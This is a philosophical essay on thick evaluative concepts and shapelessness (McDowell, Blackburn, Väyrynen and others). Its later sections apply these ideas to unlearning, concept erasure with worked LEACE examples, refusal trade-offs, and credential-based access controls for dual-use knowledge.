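On Jonathan Dancy's account, thick and thin concepts both have practical importance of their own. Water matters to someone because of something else, such as thirst, but the courage of an act matters without any such explanation, although it may count in favour of the act on one occasion and against it on another. Dancy thinks that someone who could identify courageous acts but didn't know what difference courage makes wouldn't fully have the concept. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* lists two difficulties for this account. Some philosophers think that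 a person has a reason to act only if the reason connects with something they already care about, in which case courage is no more important in itself than water. And people who reject traditional sexual morality deny that chastity has any practical importance of its own, which makes it harder to claim such importance for thick concepts in general.

Kirchin objects even to calling thick concepts an inseparable mixture, since a mixture has two ingredients. He argues that "cruel" is as thoroughly evaluative as "bad", just more specific. He finds a similar thought in Gilbert Ryle, who pointed out that reflecting, meditating and daydreaming are all kinds of thinking, but don't share a single activity of pure thinking to which each adds something different.

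Kirchin's main argument concerns what evaluation is. Hare and Blackburn treat it as being for or against something. Kirchin replies that a reader can call a novel macabre without praising or criticising it. He still counts this as evaluation, because the reader's understanding of the word includes knowing when being macabre makes a book better or worse. If evaluation can take so many forms, he argues, dividing it into a neutral description and a simple "for" or "against" seems a strange way to understand it. He doesn't claim that his argument is conclusive.

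*Thick Evaluation, by Simon Kirchin*, a review in the journal *Mind*, finds gaps at both steps. An estate agent may mention a house's vaulted ceilings without caring about them, knowing that some buyers will love them and others won't. Her choice of words also depends on other people's praise and criticism, but she doesn't seem to be evaluating anything, and Kirchin gives no clear reason to treat "macabre" differently. The reviewer's other example is "good liar", which can be praise for a spy and a warning about a business partner, yet "good" is plainly one of its parts. This objection is strong because it shows that a concept can be used to praise in one setting and condemn in another and still be divisible, so changes of this kind don't favour Kirchin's view over a separabilist one.

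### Letting evaluation help fix the description

Elstein and Hurka accept that nobody can tell what an interesting thick concept applies to without making some evaluations, but they deny that this makes the concept indivisible. In their view, McDowell and Williams refuted only the simplest kind of separabilism, in which the descriptive part alone determines what the concept applies to.

In some of Elstein and Hurka's analyses, the description gives only a general type of property, and evaluation determines which specific properties count. They take "distributively just" to mean roughly that a distribution is good because of certain properties it has as a distribution, and that these properties would make any distribution good, without specifying what the properties are. An egalitarian thinks the relevant property is equality, while someone who believes in desert thinks it is proportion to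 merit. On this analysis the two disagree about one concept, whereas a simple two-part analysis would give them different concepts of justice and they would be talking past each other. The description still sets limits, since helping a stranger can't be distributively just if it involves no distribution.

Allan Gibbard had already analysed "lewd" in a similar way in 1992. He proposed that an act is lewd if it goes beyond certain limits on sexual display and so warrants a special feeling of shock and censure towards the person. The description rules out calling intellectual arrogance lewd, but it doesn't specify the limits. Finding them requires knowing which displays warrant the feeling. The analysis would be circular if the only way to identify the feeling were to call it the one that lewdness warrants. Elstein and Hurka remove this risk of circularity by replacing the feeling with the plain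 judgement that the act is wrong.

Dancy objected to Gibbard that any amount of descriptive meaning is enough to be the whole meaning of some term, so the descriptive part of a thick term could always stand alone. Elstein and Hurka agree that it could, but not as the meaning of the original term. Without the evaluation, the description in "distributively just" applies to every distribution, including grossly unfair ones. This answers Dancy, but it also limits what separation achieves, because the remaining description can't distinguish just distributions from unjust ones.

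For virtues and vices, Elstein and Hurka add an evaluation inside the description, as they did with "evil" in cruelty. In many cases, they say, an act is courageous if it is good because the person accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods that outweigh that harm. They contrast the Spartans at Thermopylae, who died defending Greek civilisation, with a man who resists a robber demanding "A nickel or your life". This analysis evaluates both the act and the person's goal. Someone who gave up only the evaluation of the act could still tell the Spartans from the man by comparing the value of each goal with the harm. Someone who gave up both evaluations would be left with "accepts harm for some purpose", which fits the Spartans and the man equally well.

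Many people would call a soldier courageous even if he fought for an unjust cause. Elstein and Hurka allow for this, because they think the concept leaves open whether the goal must be good or the person need only blamelessly believe it is. That is reasonable, but applying the concept then takes a further judgement, about blame.

An inseparabilist could answer that the word "good" in these analyses already contains the original concept, because only someone who understands courage can tell which goals are good in the relevant way. Elstein and Hurka point out that a person could then, oddly, know that a goal is worth dying for but not whether it is worth sticking to despite distractions, because that would take a separate understanding of integrity. Their reply is convincing, but they claim to have answered only one argument, and they call their analyses sketches. We need not accept that every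 thick concept has a complete analysis of this kind, although the lack of one doesn't prove that a concept is indivisible.

### Words that people refuse to use

Most of these philosophers think the evaluation is part of a word's meaning, but Väyrynen argues that it usually comes from how people use the word. Much of his evidence concerns objectionable thick terms, which some speakers avoid because they reject the values behind them. For example, a person who sees nothing good in sexual restraint may refuse to say "Isolde is chaste" even when Isolde fits the description.

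The same person is also reluctant to say that Isolde isn't chaste, to ask whether she is, or to say that if she is chaste, so is Tristan. Saying any of these things wouldn't be calling Isolde chaste. If people asserted approval by calling someone chaste, this person should be comfortable withholding it by denying that Isolde is chaste, much as people who don't believe in witches happily say that a neighbour isn't one. Väyrynen concludes that speakers take the approval for granted rather than assert it, just as someone who asks whether a friend has stopped smoking takes it for granted that the friend used to smoke.

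Brent Kyle, who thinks the evaluation is part of the meaning, offers two other explanations. The first is that "not chaste" suggests "unchaste", just as "not happy" suggests "unhappy", and the objector doesn't want to suggest that. The second is that asking whether Isolde is chaste treats it as a real possibility, which the objector rules out. The comparison with witches gives the second explanation some support, because people who don't believe in witches don't seriously ask whether a neighbour is one. But Väyrynen's account is simpler, because it needs only one explanation.

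Another test is whether a speaker can use the word without the evaluation. Matti Eklund's example is someone who enjoyed a carnival but felt that something was missing because "it just wasn't lewd", and hopes next year's will be better. If badness were part of the meaning of "lewd", this hope should sound confused, and to many people it doesn't. But the speaker may be using the prudes' word playfully, in which case the example is weaker evidence about the word's ordinary meaning. The test is even harder to interpret with "cruel", because someone who enjoys cruelty may enjoy it because it is bad.

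Views on which a thick word only hints at an evaluation have trouble explaining why the evaluation is so hard to deny. Someone who answers a party invitation with "I have to work" suggests that they won't come, but they can add that they didn't mean that. It sounds much worse to call an act cruel and add that it wasn't bad in any way. Experiments by Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter in 2021 found that ordinary speakers agree. Väyrynen accounts for this by treating the evaluation as part of how people normally interpret the word, because everyone knows that those who use it nearly always share the values behind it. The experiments tested direct denials, not indirect cases like the carnival, so they don't decide between his view and Kyle's.

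The two views differ about whether the refused sentence is true. If being chaste requires sexual restraint to be good in some way, and it isn't, nobody is chaste. If the approval comes only from how the word is used, Isolde is chaste, and the objector is refusing to say something true. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* compares this with someone who admits that a fruit is a dried plum but won't call it a prune. Foot had explicitly rejected that comparison for "rude", because she thought a person who won't use the word is rejecting a practice of praise and blame, and "prune" involves no such practice.

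### What each side thinks could be removed

Suppose the people of a town gradually lose their disapproval of sexual display. Hare and Blackburn would expect a neutral description to remain, one that still picks out exactly the acts the townspeople used to call lewd. A visitor could learn to apply the description without knowing that anyone had ever disapproved of those acts.

Väyrynen also thinks that the disapproval could disappear without changing which acts are lewd, because it was never part of the word's meaning. He points out that such a meaning can rarely be stated in other, neutral words. His view allows the meanings of some thick terms to contain evaluations of other things, such as the goals for which courageous people take risks. Those evaluations would remain even if the general approval of courage disappeared.

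Gibbard, Elstein and Hurka can separate the disapproval from the description, but in their analyses the description that remains is only that an act goes beyond some limits on sexual display, without specifying which limits. The townspeople could still identify the acts they used to call lewd if they remembered where they had drawn the line, even if they no longer agreed with it. They couldn't do so if they lost the old standard along with the disapproval.

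For Williams, Dancy and Kirchin, no part of the concept would remain that could pick out the same acts. The townspeople could still call an act a sexual display, because lewdness implies something of the kind, but that would be a different, broader concept. Kirchin accepts that a person can call something lewd on a particular occasion without approving or disapproving of it, but he doesn't think the concept could lose all connection with approval and disapproval and still be the same concept.

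## Whether evaluative concepts follow a pattern that can be learned

Suppose a visitor arrives in that town while its people still disapprove of sexual display. The disapproval makes no sense to him, but he wants to learn the word "lewd". He lists a few hundred acts that the townspeople call lewd and a few hundred that they don't, then tries to predict whether they will call a new dance lewd. In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), John McDowell argued that such an outsider would fail. There may be no pattern in the acts for him to find until he understands what the townspeople see in them.

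### McDowell's argument

McDowell was writing against R. M. Hare and J. L. Mackie. He took both to believe that values aren't part of the world, so a person who calls an act cruel must be detecting some value-free feature of it and reacting with an attitude. As Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, explains, Hare counted the feature as part of the word's meaning and Mackie didn't, but both needed it to exist. McDowell's argument, in a form close to the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, runs as follows:

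1. If people apply an evaluative word by detecting a value-free feature and adding an attitude, then someone could learn exactly what the word applies to by learning to detect the feature, without understanding the point of the attitude.
2. Nobody who fails to understand the point of the attitude could learn this, because they couldn't go on to apply the word correctly to new cases.
3. So people don't apply evaluative words by detecting a value-free feature and adding an attitude.

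An outsider could predict how some imaginable words would be applied without sharing the values they express. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* discusses Allan Gibbard's example of a tribe, the Kumi, who have the word "gopa". They apply it when someone kills a member of another group in the face of danger, and they glory in such killings. An anthropologist who found this horrifying could still predict which killings the Kumi would call gopa. McDowell claims that real evaluative words don't work like this.

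Croom supports the claim with the example of courage. Suppose an outsider decides that "courageous" applies to acts of strength and determination in the face of conflict. A man who slaps crying babies in a hospital so that he can read in peace shows both, but nobody would call him courageous, and Croom thinks only an evaluative outlook reveals why. A simpler explanation is that the outsider chose a poor description. He could exclude the man without evaluating anything by adding that a courageous person must risk injury. Examples like this show that a particular description fails, but for McDowell to be right, every description must fail.

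An atheist can become good at predicting what believers will call blasphemous by learning what they hold sacred, although he holds nothing sacred himself. This doesn't count against McDowell's argument, because McDowell's outsider hasn't even tried to make sense of the insiders' admiration or disgust. The argument is therefore about understanding an evaluative outlook, which doesn't require agreeing with it.

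Roberts points out a larger gap. Even if outsiders do fail, cruel acts may still have a descriptive pattern, but one so hard to spot that people nearly always need the evaluation to guide them. Elstein and Hurka's analyses allow for such a pattern because they specify only a general type of property and leave the rest to evaluation. We would expect the visitor to fail with "lewd" whether the pattern is hidden or doesn't exist.

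### Shapelessness and supervenience

Philosophers call the absence of any descriptive pattern shapelessness. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, defines it as a claim about everything, actual or possible, to which an evaluative term correctly applies. The claim is that no real similarity unites these things, except one that people can understand only through an evaluation. In symbols, if E is an evaluative term, there is no descriptive condition D such that, for every possible case x,

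E(x) if and only if D(x),

where D has to be a genuine respect in which the cases are alike. An endless list of cruel acts joined by "or" wouldn't count.

Margaret Little's examples make the claim plausible for cruelty. A person can be cruel by kicking a dog, making fun of someone who is easily hurt, or forgetting a friend when sending out party invitations. But a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap isn't cruel. It is hard to say what the cruel acts share, and the spinal tap lacks, without using the idea of cruelty. On the shapeless view, the cruel acts do share their cruelty, but this similarity is evaluative.

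Shapelessness is stronger than the claim that no description has the same meaning as "cruel". "Water" doesn't mean "H₂O", but all water is H₂O, and chemists had to discover this. Similarly, a hedonist could claim that all and only pleasant things are good in themselves, while admitting that "good" doesn't mean "pleasant". If the hedonist is right, goodness has a descriptive shape. McDowell was also claiming more than that we lack a neutral word for exactly the cruel acts. Someone could coin one, but he suggested that it "might not be learnable except parasitically", by people who had already mastered "cruel".

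Nearly all philosophers accept some form of supervenience, the principle that there can be no evaluative difference without a descriptive difference. If one remark was tactful and another wasn't, something else must distinguish them, such as the words, the tone or who was listening. McDowell pointed out that supervenience doesn't guarantee a pattern, because it doesn't require all the cases with the same verdict to resemble one another descriptively.

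Verdicts can supervene on descriptions without following a pattern that anyone could learn. Suppose someone had a complete list of possible acts, each described in full detail, and tossed a coin once for each description to label it "good" or "bad". Two acts with the same description would always get the same verdict, so the verdicts would supervene on the descriptions. But nobody who had studied a million entries could predict the next one. Shapelessness doesn't imply that real verdicts are this random, since people who share an outlook do agree about new cases. The example shows only that supervenience doesn't rule out shapelessness.

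Roberts thinks that shapelessness threatens local supervenience, which says that two acts with all the same descriptive features must have the same evaluative ones. She argues that some further feature of the surroundings could always make one of two identical acts tactless, so only entire worlds that match in every detail are sure to match in value. Shapelessness doesn't require this conclusion, because the coin tosses produce no pattern even though each verdict depends only on the description of one act. Whether verdicts follow a pattern is a separate question from how much of the surroundings affects them.

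### Blackburn's reply

Simon Blackburn, who gave shapelessness its name in a 1981 reply to McDowell, thought Hare's side could accept it. The things people find funny may have nothing in common except that people laugh at them. A shared tendency to laugh is enough to group them together, so their lack of any other common feature wouldn't show that funniness is a feature of the world that people perceive. Blackburn thought moral attitudes could group acts in the same way.

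He later applied the idea to "fat↓", meaning "fat" said with contempt. According to Roberts, he allowed that people who sneer at fatness might make an exception for the singer Luciano Pavarotti, whose other qualities put him beyond contempt. In that case, the attitude affects whom the word applies to, and an outsider who could tell only who was fat would wrongly apply it to Pavarotti. Roberts adds that the example works only if nobody can list the exceptions in advance. If people always exempted great singers and nobody else, "fat and not a great singer" would be a neutral description that matched the word exactly.

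This is a good defence of the view that evaluation is an attitude, and it weakens premise 1, since the attitude can now help to select the cases. But it is little help to the visitor, who doesn't share the townspeople's reactions and so will mispredict them whether the townspeople are perceiving lewdness or expressing disapproval. Blackburn and McDowell disagree about what evaluation is, but both can accept that the things evaluated have no descriptive pattern.

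### The argument from finite learning

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that evaluative concepts must follow a pattern, because people learn evaluative words. Tsu (2012) sets out their reasoning in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*. People meet only a limited number of examples of right and wrong acts, yet they go on to judge new cases successfully. The best explanation, on this argument, is that they have picked up something the new cases share with the examples. This shared element may be extremely complex, and people may be unable to put it into words, but without it their success would be a mystery.

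Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on games suggest an objection. Tennis has something in common with chess, and chess with patience, but there may be no single property that all games share. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that such a concept still has a disjunctive pattern. If some games have property F₁, others F₂ and the rest F₃, then every game has F₁ or F₂ or F₃. Tsu accepts that this needn't be as trivial as a list of games, because new games can also have F₂. But he thinks Jackson, Pettit and Smith still have to show that such a pattern exists, and he collects several other explanations of how people learn.

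Jay Garfield doubts that people could learn an enormously complex pattern. If evaluative concepts followed a pattern simple enough to learn, he argues, someone would probably have stated it by now. This objection is weak, because people learn many things they can't state. Most native speakers of English put the words in "big red ball" in the right order without ever having heard of a rule about adjective order.

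Jonathan Dancy appeals to Eleanor Rosch's experiments on categories. People identify a robin as a bird faster than they identify a penguin as one, which suggests that they compare new cases with typical examples rather than check for a property that all birds share. John Horty's work on default reasoning offers a related explanation, in which someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, then withdraws the conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Neither process needs a property common to every bird.

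Rosch's and Horty's theories may well be right about how people think, but they don't support the claim that evaluative concepts are shapeless. A learner who applies "bird" to whatever is close enough to a typical bird is following a descriptive pattern. So is a learner who follows a set of defaults with a limited number of exceptions. Rosch and Horty give reasons to reject the idea that all instances of a concept share a single feature, but a finite learner can pick up a pattern without one.

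Long before the argument of 2000, McDowell proposed that people learn evaluative words by coming to share a way of life. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man in China who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. Chinese observers see an act of filial piety. A foreigner might watch several such performances, notice everything they have in common, and still not know why they count as piety, because he lacks the interests and feelings that make the similarity obvious to the Chinese observers.

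McDowell drew here on Wittgenstein's discussion of rules, which Croom explains with an example from Saul Kripke. A child has added only numbers below 57. Her answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", a rule that gives the same results for numbers below 57 and the answer 5 for anything else. Her examples alone don't determine how she should continue. She continues as everyone else does because of her training and the natural reactions she shares with other people. McDowell inferred that even in mathematics, going on in the same way depends on a shared practice. He therefore thought it a prejudice to suspect an evaluative practice of being irrational just because outsiders can't predict how its concepts apply to new cases.

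Addition is an odd example to use in support of the view that evaluative concepts lack a pattern, however, because it has a pattern that anyone can write down and a pocket calculator can follow. Kripke's example does establish that a learner needs some tendency to generalise in one way and not another, which helps to explain why two learners with the same examples might come to apply "cruel" differently. It doesn't show that cruel acts lack a pattern, and as Väyrynen notes, McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against the possibility that they do.

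Roberts answers more directly that learners pick up an evaluative similarity. Both leaving a conversation unnoticed and staying in it can be tactful. Interrupting someone can be impolite but tactful if it stops them from making an embarrassing mistake. People who learn "tactful" come to see what matters in such situations, even though the acts share no descriptive feature. Roberts admits that there is no decisive argument for or against shapelessness.

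Jackson, Pettit and Smith could also argue that people can tell an interruption is tactful only from its descriptive features, such as what was said, to whom and when. A human brain is finite, so it must follow some finite procedure to get from those features to a verdict, and that procedure sorts the acts. This seems right about the verdicts people actually give. But shapelessness concerns the cases to which a term correctly applies, including possible cases that no one will ever judge, and a whole community can be wrong about cruelty. The argument from learning makes it likely that human judgements follow some pattern, perhaps a very complicated one, but it leaves open whether the cases that really are cruel follow one too.

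They had a second argument, from the principle that a word applies to things because of how those things are. If right acts shared no descriptive pattern, it would be incredible that people apply "right" to them so consistently. People who defend abortion, for example, have to explain why they oppose infanticide, because everyone expects similar acts to get similar verdicts. Tsu replies that people consistently call both jadeite and nephrite "jade", though they are different minerals with different chemical structures. He also objects that any two things are alike by some measure, so the principle has little force until someone says which similarities count. The jade example is less damaging than he suggests, because "jadeite or nephrite" is a short list that is easy to learn, while a concept with no pattern would need an endless one.

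### Ordinary words without definitions

Väyrynen doubts that any of this is special to evaluation. Nobody can say what all painful experiences have in common without using the idea of pain, and philosophers have struggled to define even "horse" and "red" in other terms. If "cruel" can't be defined in words that don't presuppose it, it may be no different from other ordinary words. Children learn "horse" without a definition, so the lack of one is no evidence that a concept is hard to learn from examples.

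He also argues that many evaluative terms follow a pattern once the context is fixed. "Old" seems to have no stable pattern across redwoods and bumblebees, but among redwoods it means above a certain age. "Selfish" may be similar. Suppose that in some situation people count as selfish if they prefer a benefit for themselves to one at least ten times as large for others. Anyone can apply that test without having an opinion about selfishness. Even "good philosopher" becomes fairly predictable once a hiring committee has decided to give clarity and originality more weight than rigour.

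But somebody has to set the threshold. Väyrynen accepts that people may disagree about which standard a situation calls for, and that some situations don't settle it. An outsider who knew the committee's weights could predict its choices, but he might need to understand what the members value in philosophy to predict the weights. Context removes some apparent shapelessness, but in other cases it may just move the evaluation back a step, from who is selfish to how much selfishness people should tolerate in that situation.

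### Why organic unities and holism don't settle it

Two well-known ideas about value can look like evidence for shapelessness because both make verdicts depend on how things are combined. One is G. E. Moore's principle of organic unities, from *Principia Ethica* (1903), which says that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Moore thought that a beautiful object has little value if nobody is aware of it, and that mere awareness has little value too, but that the awareness of a beautiful object is very valuable. For two parts A and B,

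V(A with B) = V(A) + V(B) + I(A, B),

where V is value and I is whatever the combination adds or takes away.

The term I in this formula can still follow a simple rule. Suppose a child and a glass of wine each have a value of 0 in a picture, but a child drinking the wine has a value of −10. The value of the whole isn't the sum of the values of its parts, but the descriptive pattern is still easy to state. As Väyrynen observes, Moore himself allowed that all good things might share some non-evaluative property, although he denied that goodness would be that property.

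The other idea is Dancy's holism about reasons, according to which a consideration can count for one act, against another, or not at all. Under Moore's principle, by contrast, a part keeps its own value in every whole. Nate Jackson's *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (2016) retells two of Dancy's examples. In the first, having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but not if the lender had stolen it. In the second, a father has no painless way to remove a pin from his daughter's heel, and Dancy says that the pain doesn't count against removing it. The second example is doubtful, because the pain seems to be what would make a painless method preferable. It is more natural to say that the pain counts against removing the pin but the benefit outweighs it.

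The borrowed book is a convincing example of holism, and it also shows why holism doesn't entail shapelessness. Let b be 1 if someone borrowed the book and 0 otherwise, and let s be 1 if the lender had stolen it and 0 otherwise. The strength of this reason to return it to the lender is then proportional to b(1 − s). The effect of having borrowed the book depends on whether the lender had stolen it, but that dependence follows a very short rule.

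Holism would lead to shapelessness only if the exceptions had no pattern of their own. In an example from Kirchin, they seem to multiply. Refusing chocolate to a small child who badly wants it may be cruel, but it may be kind if the aim is to protect her teeth, and sharing it may be kinder still if someone has just hurt her feelings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes such exceptions to exceptions as a main motive for moral particularism, the view that principles don't determine whether an act is right. But even endless exceptions can follow a rule, as the even numbers do when treated as exceptions to the claim that whole numbers are odd. Philosophers have also treated holism and shapelessness as separable. Jackson, Pettit and Smith were prepared to accept that reasons change direction but insisted on descriptive principles. Roger Crisp and Joseph Raz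 rejected finite descriptive principles but argued that reasons don't change direction.

Philosophers also disagree about what makes a morally wise person's judgments reliable. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge think that such a person has internalised a finite and manageable set of principles that covers all of morality. *Explaining Moral Knowledge* (2014) replies that particularists can explain how someone knows that a particular act is right without assuming that they have internalised such principles. Neither side disputes that wise people judge new cases well, so their success alone can't show whether they are following principles.

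### Predictions for a trained model

Developers can test some of these ideas on a trained model because they can control its training examples. Suppose a developer trains a classifier to recognise cruelty from descriptions of physical violence and mockery, but holds back every case of cruel exclusion from a group. The developer then tests the classifier on those cases, mixed with harmless ones that resemble them, such as a girl whose classmates didn't invite her because she was abroad that week.

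If cruel acts share a learnable descriptive pattern, the classifier should recognise cruel exclusion and not flag the case of the girl who was abroad. Repeated failure would count against such a pattern, but only if the same system generalises on a concept with an agreed pattern, such as underage drinking. Otherwise the system might just be a poor learner. A single failure would prove little, because the pattern could be disjunctive, and a learner that has seen only F₁ and F₂ has no reason to expect F₃. The failures would have to continue on new kinds of cruelty after the developer had added many other kinds to the training examples.

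If there is no pattern at all, the classifier's accuracy should fall as test cases become less similar to its training examples, and adding examples of one kind of cruelty should help mainly with cases of that kind. Good results on many unfamiliar kinds of cases, including the harmless look-alikes, would be strong evidence that some pattern exists. They wouldn't refute shapelessness in the strict sense, which covers every possible case, but they would make it much less important in practice.

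Unlike the baffled visitor, a large language model has trained on an enormous amount of text in which people praise, blame, apologise and argue about whether an act was really cruel. If McDowell is right that the pattern is visible only from within an evaluative outlook, a model that absorbed these judgements might recognise new kinds of cruelty even though nobody can write down the rule it follows. A model that learned from the same examples of cruelty without that background should do much worse.

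Comparing those two models is the main test of McDowell's view. If both did equally well, the evaluative background would be unnecessary, and if both failed on new kinds of case, it would not be enough. If researchers could extract a short descriptive rule from the successful model that predicted the verdicts just as accurately, that would also count against the view. But a fair comparison is difficult. Text full of human judgements also contains many more stories about cruel exclusion, so a model trained on it might succeed by remembering similar cases. The other model would need the same stories with the evaluations removed, and it is far from clear that anyone could rewrite a story about bullying in wholly neutral words without losing facts that matter.

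Success wouldn't end the philosophical argument. The model would calculate its verdict from a description by a finite procedure, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith could say that this procedure is the complex pattern they predicted. McDowell could answer that the model learned it from people who already understood cruelty, and that no one could recognise it as a pattern without their help. Both sides would also have to allow that the human verdicts the model matched may be mistaken.

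For unlearning, the source of the ability to recognise new cases matters more than the disagreement itself. If a descriptive pattern is enough, a varied forget set might convey what the developer wants to remove. If recognition depends on an absorbed outlook, the examples can only point to an understanding the model must already have, and an edit that damaged it could leave the model less able to tell which new cases to avoid.

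## What can be removed in principle: three worked cases

When an erasure method fails on a real model, it is often unclear whether the task was impossible or the method was poor. We can distinguish the two in small invented cases, because they have few enough possibilities to check by hand.

### A child and a glass of wine

Suppose a model describes every scene with two yes/no features. C is 1 if the scene contains a child, W is 1 if it contains wine, and each is 0 otherwise. Each feature is present in half the scenes, independently of the other, so the four combinations are equally common. Harm, H, is 1 only when both are present, which happens in a quarter of the scenes.

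LEACE, the linear erasure method, removes the part of the activations that has a covariance with the label. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so here

Cov(C, H) = 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125,

and Cov(W, H) is also 0.125. Because the two features count equally, LEACE removes their sum, C + W, and leaves their difference.

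The result depends on which other features the model has. It may have a third feature, K, which is 1 when a child and wine occur together. In that case, LEACE subtracts (K − 1/4) times (2/3, 2/3, 1) from each scene's activations. The table gives each scene's position before and after erasure.

| Scene | C, W before | C, W after | C, W, K before | C, W, K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 0, 0) | (1/6, 1/6, 1/4) |
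| Child only | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (7/6, 1/6, 1/4) |
| Wine only | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (1/6, 7/6, 1/4) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2, 1/4) |

With two features, a child with wine ends up at the same point as an empty room. The model can no longer distinguish these scenes, so it can't determine whether a child is present in half of all scenes, including harmless ones. Some information about harm also remains. A reader that isn't limited to weighted sums can still determine that a scene at (1, 0) or (0, 1) is certainly harmless, and that a scene at (1/2, 1/2) has an even chance of being harmful.

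With the third feature, all four scenes stay distinct. The harmful scene is exactly the average of the three harmless ones, so by the theorem in *LEACE* (2023) no linear reader can predict harm better than a constant guess. But the first number is still above 1/3 exactly when a child is present, and the second number reveals the wine in the same way. A reader that checks both numbers, as the later layers of a neural network easily can, finds the harmful scene every time.

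Linear erasure isn't even the best option here. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calculates how much information can survive if no reader of any kind is to learn anything about the target. It assumes a finite number of possible activations, more of them than there are labels, and no activation that occurs under two labels. Perfect erasure is then always possible, and the most that can survive is

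H(X | A),

the uncertainty that remains about the activations X once someone knows the label A. (This H stands for entropy, not harm.) The child and the wine carry 2 bits of information. If a scene is harmless, three equally likely scenes remain, which is about 1.58 bits of uncertainty, and if it is harmful, none remains. On average that is 0.75 × 1.58, or about 1.19 bits.

A simple procedure reaches the bound in this case, though the bound isn't always reachable. The eraser leaves harmless scenes alone and replaces each harmful scene with one of the three harmless ones, chosen at random. Afterwards nobody can tell which scenes were harmful. The procedure also does less damage than using LEACE to edit the two features. A reader can still correctly say five times out of six whether the original scene contained a child, compared with three times out of four after LEACE. However, the eraser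 has to recognise a child with wine to replace the scene.

### A record sent to the wrong doctor

Suppose Ana and Ben have different doctors, and a system sends each doctor one patient's record at a time. Let R be 1 if the record is Ana's and D be 1 if the recipient is Ana's doctor. Sending a record is harmful when exactly one of the two is 1, since it then goes to the wrong doctor. If all four pairings are equally common,

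Cov(R, H) = 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0,

and Cov(D, H) is also 0. Ana's record is harmful half the time and so is Ben's, which means that neither the record nor the recipient predicts harm by itself.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that for a yes/no label, LEACE removes at most one direction, and none if the covariance is zero. If the model holds only R and D, LEACE therefore leaves the activations unchanged. Its guarantee still holds, because a linear reader could not predict the mismatch even before erasure. But anyone who compares the patient with the doctor can detect the mismatch with certainty.

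He and colleagues also propose a version of LEACE that works within groups. If the groups here are the two recipients, R does predict harm within each one, because Ana's doctor should receive only Ana's record and Ben's doctor only Ben's. The method therefore removes R altogether. No reader can then detect a mismatch, but the model also loses the information about whose record it is sending. No perfect eraser could preserve more information, since the bound for this case is 1 bit out of 2.

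The method was intended for a different use, which reveals a related problem with erasing a single fact. A hospital might share numerical summaries of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but hide whether a patient has a chest tube because that would reveal past treatment. In the 19,237 X-rays that He and colleagues studied, about 88% of those with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the rest.

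Suppose an eraser makes the summaries look the same overall for patients with and without tubes, but the summaries still help with the diagnosis. Then, among patients with the same diagnosis, the summaries must differ by tube status. If they didn't, the summaries for patients with tubes would look like collapsed lungs more often than the others, so the two groups would differ overall. He and colleagues proved that this happens whenever tube status and diagnosis are associated. In practice, they found that tube status remained detectable within each diagnosis after LEACE. A stronger eraser wouldn't help, because anyone who knew the diagnosis could still get information about tube status from the summaries.

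### The same request from a thousand people

Suppose 1,000 people ask a model the same question, word for word, about how attackers get into a database through a login form. Ten of them plan such an attack. The model receives no chat history or account details, so its input is identical every time.

The parameters turn this input into probabilities for the possible outputs, including a probability q that the model refuses. On average, the model refuses 10q malicious users and 990q legitimate ones, or 99 legitimate users for every malicious one, whatever the value of q. Refusing all 10 malicious requests and no others would require q to be 1 for them and 0 for the rest. Unlearning can change q, but q will still be the same for all 1,000 requests because the input is identical.

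A developer can still choose q sensibly. If answering a malicious request does harm L and refusing a legitimate one does harm r, refusing everyone is better when 10L is greater than 990r, which means L is more than 99 times r. That could easily be true of instructions for growing a dangerous virus and false of a question about login forms. It would help if malicious users tended to phrase their questions differently, but they can copy a student's wording and lie about who they are.

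### Checking who is asking

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes supplying the missing facts from outside the conversation. Experts in a field would sort its sensitive topics into categories and choose a check for each. In pathogen biology, basic knowledge might stay open to everyone, while laboratory protocols for gene editing might require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. When the model's output fell into a restricted category, the system would look up the user's credentials and then answer, refuse or log the exchange more closely.

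This lets the system tell some of the thousand requests apart. Suppose 900 of the 990 legitimate users hold the required certificate, and so does one of the 10 malicious users. The system would refuse nine malicious users and 90 legitimate ones, or 10 legitimate users for every malicious one, instead of 99. But it would still answer the malicious user who has a certificate. A credential is evidence of someone's identity and training, but their intentions may differ from those of most people who hold it.

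Some of the drawbacks look small on average. Wybitul estimates that an identity check would cost under $2 per user, paid once, and that requiring verification for every query about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. Existing safety classifiers wrongly refuse about 0.5%. But most of the queries that need verification would presumably come from biologists, medical staff and students, and the requirement could affect most of what some of them ask.

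Linking requests to real identities also creates risks of surveillance and leaks. Legitimate researchers may live in countries where the required certificate doesn't exist, so Wybitul suggests manual approval for them. Some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of parts that harmless work also needs, leaving no obvious line between categories. Wybitul presents the framework as a high-level proposal and hasn't tested it, so "will solve" in the title is too confident. Still, verification can take into account who is asking, which no change to the model's parameters can do alone.

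Unlearning could be part of such a system. A company could give the public a model without the sensitive knowledge and give verified users the full model. Wybitul considers this secure but impractical, since a company might need dozens of versions. Wybitul sketches an alternative in which the company would unlearn each category of sensitive knowledge from the main model and train it into a small module that only authorised users can use. An attacker who kept the module from activating, to avoid detection, would also lose access to the knowledge inside it.

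### Rebuilding removed knowledge from what is left

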